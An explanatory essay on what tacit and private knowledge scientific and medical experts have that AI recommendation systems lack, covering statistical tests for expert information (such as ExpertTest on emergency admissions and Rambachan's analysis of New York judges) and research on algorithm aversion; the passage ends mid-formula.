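# Tacit expert knowledge and the rejection of AI recommendations in science

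## What do scientific experts know that an AI recommendation system does not?

In science and medicine, an AI recommendation system proposes or ranks options for a person to accept or reject, such as compounds to make, experiments to run or diagnoses to consider. An expert's decision not to follow a proposal is called a rejection, or an override in hospitals. Some rejections are mistakes, while others rest on knowledge that the system lacks and that the expert often cannot put into words. A colleague may be unable to tell a sound rejection from a mistaken one, so a laboratory or hospital deciding how far to trust its experts over its software first has to ask what the experts might know that the software lacks.

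Pat Walters's blog post *Generative Molecular Design Isn't As Easy As People Make It Look* (Practical Cheminformatics, 2024) describes filtering a set of AI proposals step by step. Walters asked DiffLinker, a program that designs chemical bridges between molecular fragments, for 1,000 molecules aimed at a protein involved in tumour growth, and kept 88. Walters first removed duplicates, then molecules with rings that seldom occur in ChEMBL, a large database of known compounds, then molecules with unstable or reactive groups, and finally molecules with distorted shapes. One rule removed 130 molecules. It excludes any molecule in which a carbon outside a ring sits between two atoms such as oxygen or nitrogen, because acid tends to break that linkage. Yet more than 90 marketed drugs contain such linkages, and Walters thought the filtering was "probably too aggressive". Walters also disliked some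 of the remaining 88 molecules, and gave no reason for disliking two types of bridge beyond being "not crazy about" them.

Chemists may well be right to dislike certain bridges, even though they give hardly any reason for it, while the easily stated rule about carbon linkages is sometimes wrong. This exercise involved no lab work, but even in real projects chemists do not usually make the compounds they reject, so they rarely learn which ones they should have kept.

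DiffLinker's output was crude, but newer systems do better. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) reports a blinded test in which four medicinal chemists each saw 12 pairs of molecules. In each pair, one molecule came from an AI agent and the other was a similar real compound that the researchers had held back. None of the chemists identified the AI's molecule reliably better than chance. The test was small, and a chemist would have needed at least ten correct answers out of 12 to make luck an unlikely explanation. Still, it suggests that current AI proposals are less often obviously absurd, so chemists who reject them must be relying on something else.

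### Knowledge that people cannot tell

The knowledge that experts have and an AI recommendation system lacks is usually called tacit knowledge, an idea that comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills. A cyclist knows how to keep their balance but cannot say how, and may ride well while believing a false explanation of it. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. He calls awareness of the acts subsidiary and awareness of the ride focal, and holds that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A cyclist who concentrated fully on each muscle would be unable to ride.

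Recognition works the same way on this view. A doctor identifies a disease, or a taxonomist an insect, by relying on many small clues while attending to the whole appearance, and both learn to do this by practising under a teacher. Polanyi mentions the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

Polanyi cites an experiment that is important for judging experts because it shows that people can have reliable expectations but explain them wrongly. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked.

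Polanyi thought analysis could explain part of a skill, since a motion study can identify some of the muscular acts involved. The sociologist Harry Collins asked how much tacit knowledge people could write down if they tried. His paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or words.

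Collins studied attempts to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once set vibrating, which matters for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists express this as a quality factor, which is higher for a longer ring. For about 20 years a Moscow group had claimed values up to 400 million, while nobody outside Moscow had got past about 50 million. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of suspending a Russian crystal but reached only 20 million, and the Russians later found that the crystal was a poor one. After another week of joint work in June 1999, the group passed 100 million, and they got a similar result with American-grown sapphire. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. So the Russians did have a technique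 that others could learn, and special crystals cannot be the whole explanation. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Such knowledge goes unwritten for different reasons. A scientist may keep a trick secret, or a journal may have no room for it. An experimenter may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer may not know what to ask. People can learn some things only by seeing or feeling them. Some habits matter although nobody has noticed, and scientists have some abilities without knowing how they work, much as people can speak grammatically without knowing how they do it.

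In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and its shared standards. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins holds that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but that the collective kind resists this "as far as we can foresee". Collins adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. So when an expert says "I can't explain it", that doesn't show that nobody could.

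### Why tacit knowledge is not the same as private information

The value of an expert's rejection depends more on whether the system already has the facts behind the expert's judgement than on whether the expert can put that judgement into words. Private information is information relevant to the outcome that the expert has and nobody has given the system.

Private information is different from tacit knowledge. Suppose a doctor learns from a patient's daughter that the patient takes blood thinners, and the hospital's software has no record of it. The doctor has private information, but it isn't tacit, and the doctor's advantage disappears once somebody enters it into the software. Now suppose a chemist glances at a molecular structure and dislikes it without being able to say why. If such reactions are reliable, the chemist has tacit knowledge. But the AI system receives the same structure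 as input, so the chemist may have no private information.

Suppose an expert judges two cases differently even though the system has identical inputs for both. If, over many such pairs, the differences in judgment tend to match differences in outcome, the expert has information the system lacks, whether or not the expert can say what it is. Researchers can use statistical tests to look for this pattern in past decisions.

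When an expert and a system have the same information, enough data could in principle teach the system the expert's skill without anyone putting it into words. Programs learn to recognise faces, one of Polanyi's own examples of tacit knowledge, from labelled photographs. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, according to Practical Cheminformatics, a group from Microsoft and Novartis asked 35 Novartis chemists to choose between pairs of molecules and trained a model on their choices. Such a model learns what chemists prefer rather than what works, so it can copy their mistakes along with their skill. Where there are few outcomes to learn from, a chemist may continue to outperform the system on the same information for a long time.

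Some knowledge is both tacit and private. For example, a nuclear physicist may be able to feel, through a precision tool, that a tiny fuel capsule is sitting wrongly. The software lacks this information, and the physicist cannot describe the feeling well enough to type it in. Somebody would have to build a sensor to supply it.

### What scientific records leave out

AI systems for science learn largely from what scientists have published or entered in databases, and much of what scientists know is never recorded in either. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on laboratory and field science, in subjects from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. Many doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge.

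The study's examples are of different kinds. One researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and finds that image software is still much worse at it. Cameras can record chimpanzees too, so the problem seems to be a shortage of training data. A biochemist said that AI cannot plan a whole experiment because it does not know her timeline or how the stations in her laboratory connect. A floor plan and a schedule would supply much of this private information. The feel of the fuel capsule, another example from the study, is harder to convey to an AI.

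The interviews are most useful for explaining why laboratories write down so little. Some had shelves of binders that often went unread, and others had abandoned several attempts at a digital archive. One participant said that people would rather work than document, and that "afterwards you don't remember certain parts". A fusion scientist called the result "tribal knowledge". Most of this is relational in Collins's sense. The study is weaker evidence about what AI cannot do. The participants were mostly early in their careers and probably more open to AI than their colleagues, and the researchers recorded participants' opinions of AI (usually of chatbots) without testing any system on the tasks.

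*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces the same gap to the training data. Journals favour conclusions over process and positive results over negative ones, so the literature seldom records that a reagent behaves differently from one supplier to the next, or that a published protocol works only after an unpublished adjustment. In the paper's running example, the search for solid electrolytes for batteries, some synthesis routes regularly produce unwanted by-products that the published protocol does not mention. Some conductivity figures reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material. Several groups have tried certain families of material and dropped them without reporting it. A system trained on the papers could well recommend one of those families because the published evidence looks good, and a chemist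 who had watched it fail would be right to reject the recommendation.

Letting the system search the literature does not help, because the missing results were never published. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry*, a review of drug chemistry, describes the same skew in that field, where toxicity, instability and trouble in scaling up are all under-reported. But failed experiments can be put into words, and they are usually recorded in somebody's notebook. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for new compounds. This suggests that the gap need not be permanent, since a system can learn from a laboratory's failures when it has access to them.

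### Five causes of a rejection

An expert might reject an AI recommendation because they have information the system lacks. They might also reject it because they have a different goal, judge inconsistently, are systematically biased or are following their own incentives.

In chemistry, the information that an expert has and an AI system lacks is often local to the lab. *SynTwins* (2025) notes that the molecules a chemist can make vary between research environments, and the chemist knows which chemicals are in stock. Experts may also have information they could state but no good way to enter it. For *MolecularCanvas* (2026), Dong, Sheng and colleagues interviewed six drug designers, who often knew exactly which part of a molecule to change and which to keep, but had to mark up pictures or point to atoms in text codes to tell a chatbot this. Participants in *Supporting Medicinal Chemists in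 Iterative Hypothesis Generation for Drug Target Identification* (2025) also wanted to upload their own data to correct gaps in the AI's reasoning.

An expert can also accept every prediction a system makes and still reject its proposal, because the expert has other goals. When Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used AI to design antibiotics, they discarded candidates that resembled any of 559 known antibacterial compounds. Those candidates might have killed bacteria very well, but the team wanted new mechanisms to get round existing resistance. The team also wanted compounds that were easy to synthesise, which the software could estimate only roughly. The team screened the designs for calculated synthetic complexity before asking chemical suppliers about 80 of them, but only two could be made, according to MIT News'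 *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*. One of the two worked in mice. Moro (2026), in *The Chemical Imitation Game*, thinks that newer generators have substantially narrowed this gap in synthesis, but that no single objective function yet captures the weighing of considerations such as patents, selectivity and fit with the wider research programme.

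Inconsistency is a weaker reason for rejecting a recommended molecule. The same expert might accept it next week, or another chemist might accept it today. Chemists commonly disagree widely when they rank molecules by ease of synthesis, according to *Integrating Computational and Experimental Workflows for Accelerated Organic Materials Discovery*. Some of that disagreement may come from private information, since their laboratories stock different materials. But if they are all ranking for the same laboratory, some of the rankings must be wrong.

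Bias, unlike inconsistency, skews judgments in the same direction every time. The rule that removed 130 of Walters's molecules is consistent, but it would also remove molecules with linkages found in dozens of successful drugs. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) studied how chemists simplify such choices. Experts can also be biased against the source of the advice. "We do not trust the models because they are black boxes," one participant told Dong and colleagues. Some distrust is reasonable, but distrust that leads experts to give the advice less weight than its accuracy warrants is called algorithm aversion.

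Incentives can affect an expert's decision when the consequences for the expert differ from those for the patient or the project. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) reports that roundtable participants said clinicians worry about who will bear responsibility for decisions influenced by AI. Doctors may then find it safer for themselves to follow customary practice, even when the software's advice is better for the patient. This differs from ordinary caution, such as that of a neuroscientist who told Hou and colleagues that a single AI error in surgery could kill a rat after months of training. That loss would harm the experiment itself, so avoiding it is a legitimate goal.

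Several of these causes can act at once. A chemist may reject a compound because it contains a suspect linkage, because the last batch of the starting material was bad, and because they do not want to defend a machine's idea to sceptical collaborators. The chemist will probably cite the linkage, which is the easiest reason to say aloud. They may be sincere, as were the people in the shock experiment when they named the wrong syllables. Whether someone can fluently explain a rejection is therefore only weak evidence of whether it was sound.

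## How can a rejection based on private information be told from a mistaken one?

An expert's explanation is a poor guide to whether a rejection was sound, so researchers look at outcomes. A single outcome rarely settles the matter, because a chemist who turns down a compound that would have failed may have known something about it or may have been lucky. Over hundreds of decisions, luck becomes less plausible, and researchers can test whether the chemist's choices predict success and failure better than the system's inputs alone could.

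### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

The simplest approach is to check whether the expert or the system is right more often. But an expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that it lacks, as Alur, Laine and colleagues showed in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) with a small mathematical model. In the model, an outcome Y depends on two quantities, X and U, and on chance:

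Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm receives only X. The expert sees both quantities but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is above or below zero:

Expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Here sign(X) is +1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a hospital, Y might be how ill a patient becomes, X the test results on file, and U what the patient tells the doctor. The noise in the expert's prediction represents inconsistency, which Alur and colleagues illustrate by citing a finding that judges give longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly loses.

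They simulated the model with X spread evenly between −2 and 2, U spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both noise terms following a bell curve with a variance of 1. The algorithm's best prediction is X, and its average squared error was 1.33. The expert's was 2.67, and the best possible rescaling of the expert's predictions reduced it only to 1.92. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would drop the expert, even though the expert's prediction contains sign(U), which no algorithm limited to X can supply. Algebra shows that subtracting sign(X) from the expert's prediction and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction lowers the expected error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

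A second expert might ignore U and predict sign(X) plus noise, which adds nothing to the algorithm. With the same numbers, this expert's expected error is also 2.67, because the first expert's crude use of U loses as much accuracy as it gains. So the two experts are equally accurate, although only the first knows anything that the algorithm doesn't.

### Swapping decisions between matched cases

To separate the two experts, Alur and colleagues test the hypothesis that, for anyone who already knows X, the expert's prediction carries no further information about the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as

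Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Ŷ is the expert's prediction. The hypothesis is true of the second expert and false of the first. If the data contradict it, the expert is drawing on something relevant that X does not contain, and might therefore improve on any algorithm trained on X, however sophisticated.

Their procedure, ExpertTest, works like this for yes-or-no decisions:

1. Pair up cases that are identical, or nearly so, in the inputs that the algorithm receives.
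2. Count the expert's errors in the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and work out how often the swapped decisions contain fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties by a coin toss. This fraction is, in effect, the p-value: the chance that an expert with no private information would have done so well.

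If the expert knows nothing beyond X, chance determines which of two cases with the same X got which decision, so swapping the decisions should do no harm on average. If swapping them usually makes things worse, the expert was using something other than X to tell the cases apart.

Most swaps leave the number of errors unchanged, because the expert made the same decision in both cases or both cases turned out the same way. But suppose two patients look identical to the algorithm, and a doctor admits the one who later needs urgent treatment and sends home the one who recovers. Swapping those decisions creates two errors, a missed emergency and an unnecessary admission. Every harmful swap adds one error of each kind, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one considers the first than the second.

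In simulations of the first expert, each with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, ExpertTest detected the private information in 94% of runs. When the researchers also matched cases on U, leaving the expert with no private information, the test gave a false positive in 3% of runs.

### Emergency doctors and the Glasgow-Blatchford score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The comparison algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23 based on nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

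The researchers treated an admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, which meant needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these patients whom doctors or the score would admit, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they would send home.

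| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone who scores above 1 would catch nearly as many serious cases as the doctors did and send more of the other patients home. A cut-off of 7 would give the most correct decisions but send home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome, which is another reason not to judge by overall accuracy. Still, on these figures the score looks at least as good as the doctors.

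ExpertTest nevertheless detected that the doctors were using information the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only 2 would have removed them. The p-value was below 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 rounds of swapping.

A smaller run, with 100 pairs, is easy to check by hand. Five swaps would have added errors and one would have removed them, so only six pairs matter. Each has an even chance of a swap, which makes 64 equally likely combinations. The swapped decisions beat the real ones only if the helpful swap happens and none of the five harmful ones does, which is 1 combination in 64. They tie if no swap happens, or if the helpful swap happens along with exactly one harmful one, which makes 1 + 5 = 6 combinations. Half of the ties count, so

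p = 1/64 + ½ × 6/64 = 4/64 ≈ 0.06

This matches the 0.061 that the researchers reported, which would not usually count as significant. The same calculation for 42 swaps against 2 gives a probability of less than one in a billion.

The result is strong but narrow, because it concerns only nine inputs. A model given the whole hospital record might capture some or all of what the doctors used. The nine inputs omit the patient's age, for example, and blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Sometimes the record lists a patient's blood thinners, and sometimes the doctor has to ask. ExpertTest cannot show which facts the doctors relied on, or whether they could have stated them.

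The score also rounds some measurements into bands, so part of the doctors' advantage might have come from seeing the exact figures. No two patients had identical exact values, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps still added errors and 6 removed them. Rounding therefore probably explains little of the result.

Two features of the data may have made the doctors look better informed than they were. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome, so admission itself could make a bad outcome more likely. A borderline bleed might lead to treatment in an admitted patient and stop by itself in one at home, and both decisions would then look correct whatever the doctors knew. The researchers reply that a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on such treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also could not see patients who returned to a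 hospital outside the system, so they counted some failed discharges as successes. Only a large number of such cases could produce 42 against 2, but they could account for some of the 42.

Using ExpertTest on rejected AI proposals also requires enough cases. In a further simulation, every pair contained one good and one bad outcome, and an expert had to tell which was which with no help from X. With 1,200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who got about 60% of pairs right, but with 200 cases, the expert had to get about 75% right for the same chance. Real data contain fewer useful pairs, as only 44 of the 1,000 hospital pairs contributed anything to the test.

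The pairs must also be close matches. When Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three inputs and forced all of them into pairs, the test indicated private information every time, although the expert had none. The paired cases had different inputs, and the expert was responding to that difference.

Close matches would be hard to find for molecules, which take far more than nine numbers to describe. The researchers suggest matching cases on the algorithm's prediction as an alternative. A company could pair molecules that its software scored equally and see whether its chemists' choices still predicted success. But a positive result would then be weaker evidence of private information, because the chemists might be using only tacit knowledge of structures that the software also receives.

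### When the expert's decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's decision does not affect what happens next. This assumption fails when experts act in order to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) found this in *Discretion in the Loop*, when they adapted the test to a working system for advising students at Georgia State University. Software warned advisers about students at academic risk, and the advisers decided what to do. After each meeting, they logged which of 20 kinds of action they had taken, such as correcting a student's timetable. The researchers had usable data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students who had looked alike on enrolment and swapped the advisers' recorded actions between them.

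If, among similar students, those whose adviser took some action got better grades, the adviser may have known something about them, or the action may simply have helped. Schechtman and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which they call expertly targeted action. The action must help the student, the adviser must have chosen it because of information that the algorithm lacks, and it must help more because of that information. For example, an adviser learned that a student could not walk far and found classes in buildings close together. They prove that data on students' records, actions and outcomes can never establish all three conditions, because different causal explanations can produce exactly the same statistics. A statistical link between action and outcome is necessary but not sufficient, so the test can identify possible cases of expert action but cannot confirm them.

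The link can also be negative, because an adviser who spots trouble early will contact students who then do badly. Counting only good results would make that adviser look harmful, so the researchers looked for links in both directions. They found them for five of the 20 actions. Making a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a timetable, warning about progress towards a degree and asking the student to book an appointment were associated with lower grades.

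These five made up 5,615 of the advisers' 8,385 actions, and Schechtman and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the actions may have been expertly targeted. That is a very generous upper estimate, because it counts every use of an action as expert if the action passed the test overall. Advisers routinely recommended a timetable to most students. Many students asked for one, and students who ask about next term's classes probably intend to come back anyway.

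The advisers' notes give better evidence that they had private information. The notes mention a student with nowhere permanent to live, and another who was at college mainly because of pressure from their father. But of the 166 reasons that the researchers counted for asking a student to book an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement. The most common of these was that the student had missed an appointment or never made one, which software could find in a calendar.

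The study matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, not on the grades they earned later. An adviser who had merely looked at last term's grades could therefore seem to have information that was unavailable to the algorithm. The data also lacked the software's risk scores, so nobody could check whether advisers were right when they disagreed with it. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling what each expert sees, as in a radiology experiment described later.

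### Outcomes that nobody sees

The hospital study worked because patients whom doctors wrongly sent home tended to come back. In many other settings, the outcome is observed only if the expert approves. An employer, for example, does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. This is the problem of selective labels (in machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome). According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to certain patients, estimates of how accurately they diagnose it can be wrong.

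Selective labels are an especially severe problem in drug discovery, because a compound that nobody makes has no outcome. Suppose a system proposes 100 compounds, a chemist has 40 of them made, and 10 work. If only 3 of the 60 rejected compounds would have worked, the chemist saved the company a great deal of effort, but if 30 would have worked, choosing 40 compounds at random would have done better on average. The company can't tell from its records which case it is in, because the 60 rejected compounds were never tested.

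ExpertTest cannot tell a rejection based on private information from a mistaken one, because it gets information only from pairs in which the expert accepted one compound and rejected the other, and the rejected compound's outcome is always missing.

Researchers might try to estimate a rejected compound's result from those of similar compounds that the chemist accepted. But many methods for doing this assume that past decisions depended on nothing relevant beyond the recorded features, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. Here, that means assuming the chemist had no private information, which is the question at issue. Two compounds may look alike on file although the chemist rejected one for a good reason that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows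 for a decision maker who sees more than the algorithm, but can then give only a range of possible answers.

Agreement among experts makes the gap harder to fill. If chemists disagree about a type of molecule, somebody will probably make a few examples, but if they all reject it, a model trained on the results can only extrapolate. Nobody can then assess the accuracy of the humans or the machine, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that collecting more outcomes under a fixed rule for accepting and rejecting is not enough to improve the predictions or the decisions. Walters's rule against certain carbon linkages is such a rule. A laboratory that always applied it would never make a molecule with one of those linkages, so it would never produce evidence that the rule was too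 strict.

### Finding mistakes when outcomes are missing

Researchers can sometimes show that an expert's decisions must include mistakes, even when some outcomes are missing. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a way to do this and applies it to New York City judges deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The law there asks judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. If the judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether they would have appeared.

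A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may have learned something in the courtroom, or may weigh the two kinds of error differently, for instance by considering it worse to detain someone needlessly than to release someone who then fails to appear. Rambachan proves that these explanations can justify practically any pattern of decisions unless researchers restrict both which characteristics of a defendant may affect how the judge weighs the errors and how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

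Suppose a judge may apply different standards to defendants of different races and ages, but not to defendants who differ only in their past record. Within one race and age group, the judge should release people whose risk seems below some threshold and detain the rest. The judge can use any private information to estimate that risk. But if the estimates are accurate on average, no set of released defendants in that group will miss court more often than a set of detained defendants would have if released. If one does, the judge has misranked the two sets by risk, and private information can't explain the error.

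New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Rambachan uses this to put limits on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear in court. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 low-risk defendants, and 5 of those released fail to appear. Even if all 5 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total could not exceed 10. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 4 of them fail to appear. At most 6 of the 30 whom this judge detained, or 20%, would therefore have failed to appear. If the strict judge also releases a set of higher-risk defendants of the same race and age, and 30% of them fail to appear, the judge has made a systematic mistake.

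Rambachan looked for such reversals among the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. A model trained on defendants whom other judges had released was used to sort defendants by risk. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, even if their standards are allowed to vary with the defendant's race and age (the published version, Rambachan 2024, gives the same figure). That figure is adjusted for the number of tests. Without the adjustment, 48% of the judges failed the test. A judge who passed might still be making mistakes that the limits on the missing outcomes were too loose to expose.

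The mistakes mostly involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, because judges reacted too little to the difference between them. For the judges who made mistakes, letting an algorithm decide only these very low-risk and very high-risk cases never produced worse results and improved a combined measure of detention and missed court dates by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case could make that measure up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates. Both figures are based on worst-case assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

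An expert can have private information and still make systematic mistakes. Rambachan's method allows for every judge having private information, and some still fail its test for systematic mistakes. ExpertTest can show that doctors know something useful without showing that they use it well. So a company would not be justified in accepting every rejection because its chemists have private information, or in ignoring the chemists because they make mistakes.

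To use Rambachan's method on its chemists, a company would have to assign AI proposals to them at random and let each decide alone which to make. It would also have to state in advance which considerations, such as cost or patents, can legitimately change a chemist's standards. Some of the chemists would have to be lenient enough to make most of what the others reject. If all of them reject the same kind of molecule, the company can only find out whether they are mistaken by making some of the rejected molecules, ideally chosen at random.

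## Why do experts reject advice that is better than their own judgment?

Rambachan's judges could have had private information and still made systematic mistakes. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1950s. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed 20 studies that compared human and formula-based forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Algorithm Aversion*, 2015). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and beat humans far more often than they lost.

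These studies compared ways of combining information, which is only part of an expert's work. Some formulas use human judgments as inputs. For example, Dietvorst and colleagues included ratings of interviews and essays in a formula to predict the success of business students. An expert may be good at noticing things but worse than a formula at weighing them.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for the leg, so the psychologist can safely predict that he will stay at home. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that the broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because people can establish it with high accuracy and it is closely linked to staying at home. Meehl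 thought that mental health professionals rarely have evidence that clear.

Experts who look for broken legs tend to find too many, because almost every patient or molecule is unusual in some way and few of these oddities justify overruling a formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Overruling it helps only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The odds that it is wrong are 1 to 4 before the expert notices anything, so whatever the expert notices must be more than four times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. For a formula that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19 times. A broken leg easily passes that test, but an impression that a patient is unusually determined probably doesn't.

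A few exceptions made on weak grounds can cancel out the good ones. For example, an expert might see 100 cases and have a formula that is right 80% of the time. The expert spots two real broken legs, but also overrules the formula in ten ordinary cases, where it would have been right about eight times. The expert therefore corrects two errors through knowledge and two through luck, but adds eight new ones. Never overruling the formula would have led to fewer errors.

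### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out when people reject a better forecaster. In one, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used application data to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model used the same data to predict the same students' ranks.

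Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and learned the true results. Depending on their group, they saw how well they had done, how well the model had done, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten cases. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

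People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the experiments with business students, and 90% to 97% larger in two experiments that asked people to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human ones, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Those 610 were still among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to one's own opinion cannot be the whole explanation.

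Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the larger human errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Some of the disappointment was reasonable, because people expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it managed 6. Rejecting the model was harder to defend for people who still thought it more likely than themselves to be exactly right, yet seeing its results made them modestly less likely to choose it. In that experiment, 63% of them chose it if they had not seen its results, and 55% if they had.

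In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers told people the model's average error in advance and let some of them change its forecasts. The table shows how many chose to use the model.

| Task and participants | No changes allowed | May overrule 10 of 20 forecasts | May adjust every forecast within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 73% | 76% (10 percentiles) |
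| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 77% | 75% (5 ranks) |
| School test scores, 816 people online | 47% | not tested | 71% (10 percentiles), 71% (5), 68% (2) |

Letting people move a forecast by just 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them move it by 10. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average. Forecasts were generally more accurate because more people used the model and stayed close to it.

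This remedy is of limited use to a chemist, who must either make a molecule or not and cannot adjust the proposal by 2 percentiles. The right to overrule 10 of 20 forecasts is closer to a veto, and its results were mixed. People who had this right and chose the model overruled it 8.5 times on average in the first experiment and 7.4 times in the second. In the first experiment, people with this right still did better than those who could change nothing, but in the second they did no better, even though far more of them had adopted the model. This was partly because those in the group who turned the model down were especially poor forecasters. But those who used it also made large changes, as one would expect of people who see too many broken-leg exceptions.

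### Lay people may prefer algorithms while experts discount all advice

The results so far might suggest that people simply dislike algorithms, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people often prefer them to human advisers. They measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

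In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice. Those who believed that the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, against 30% for those who believed that it came from other people. The results were similar when people forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. A group of 119 researchers, asked to predict the attraction result, expected on average that people would favour the human advice.

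The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants did not avoid the model either before seeing any results. It also matters whose judgment the algorithm would replace. On the airline task, 88% of Logg's participants chose the algorithm over another person's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Preferring an algorithm to a human adviser is also different from giving it enough weight. If a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best weight is

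weight = E² / (E² + A²)

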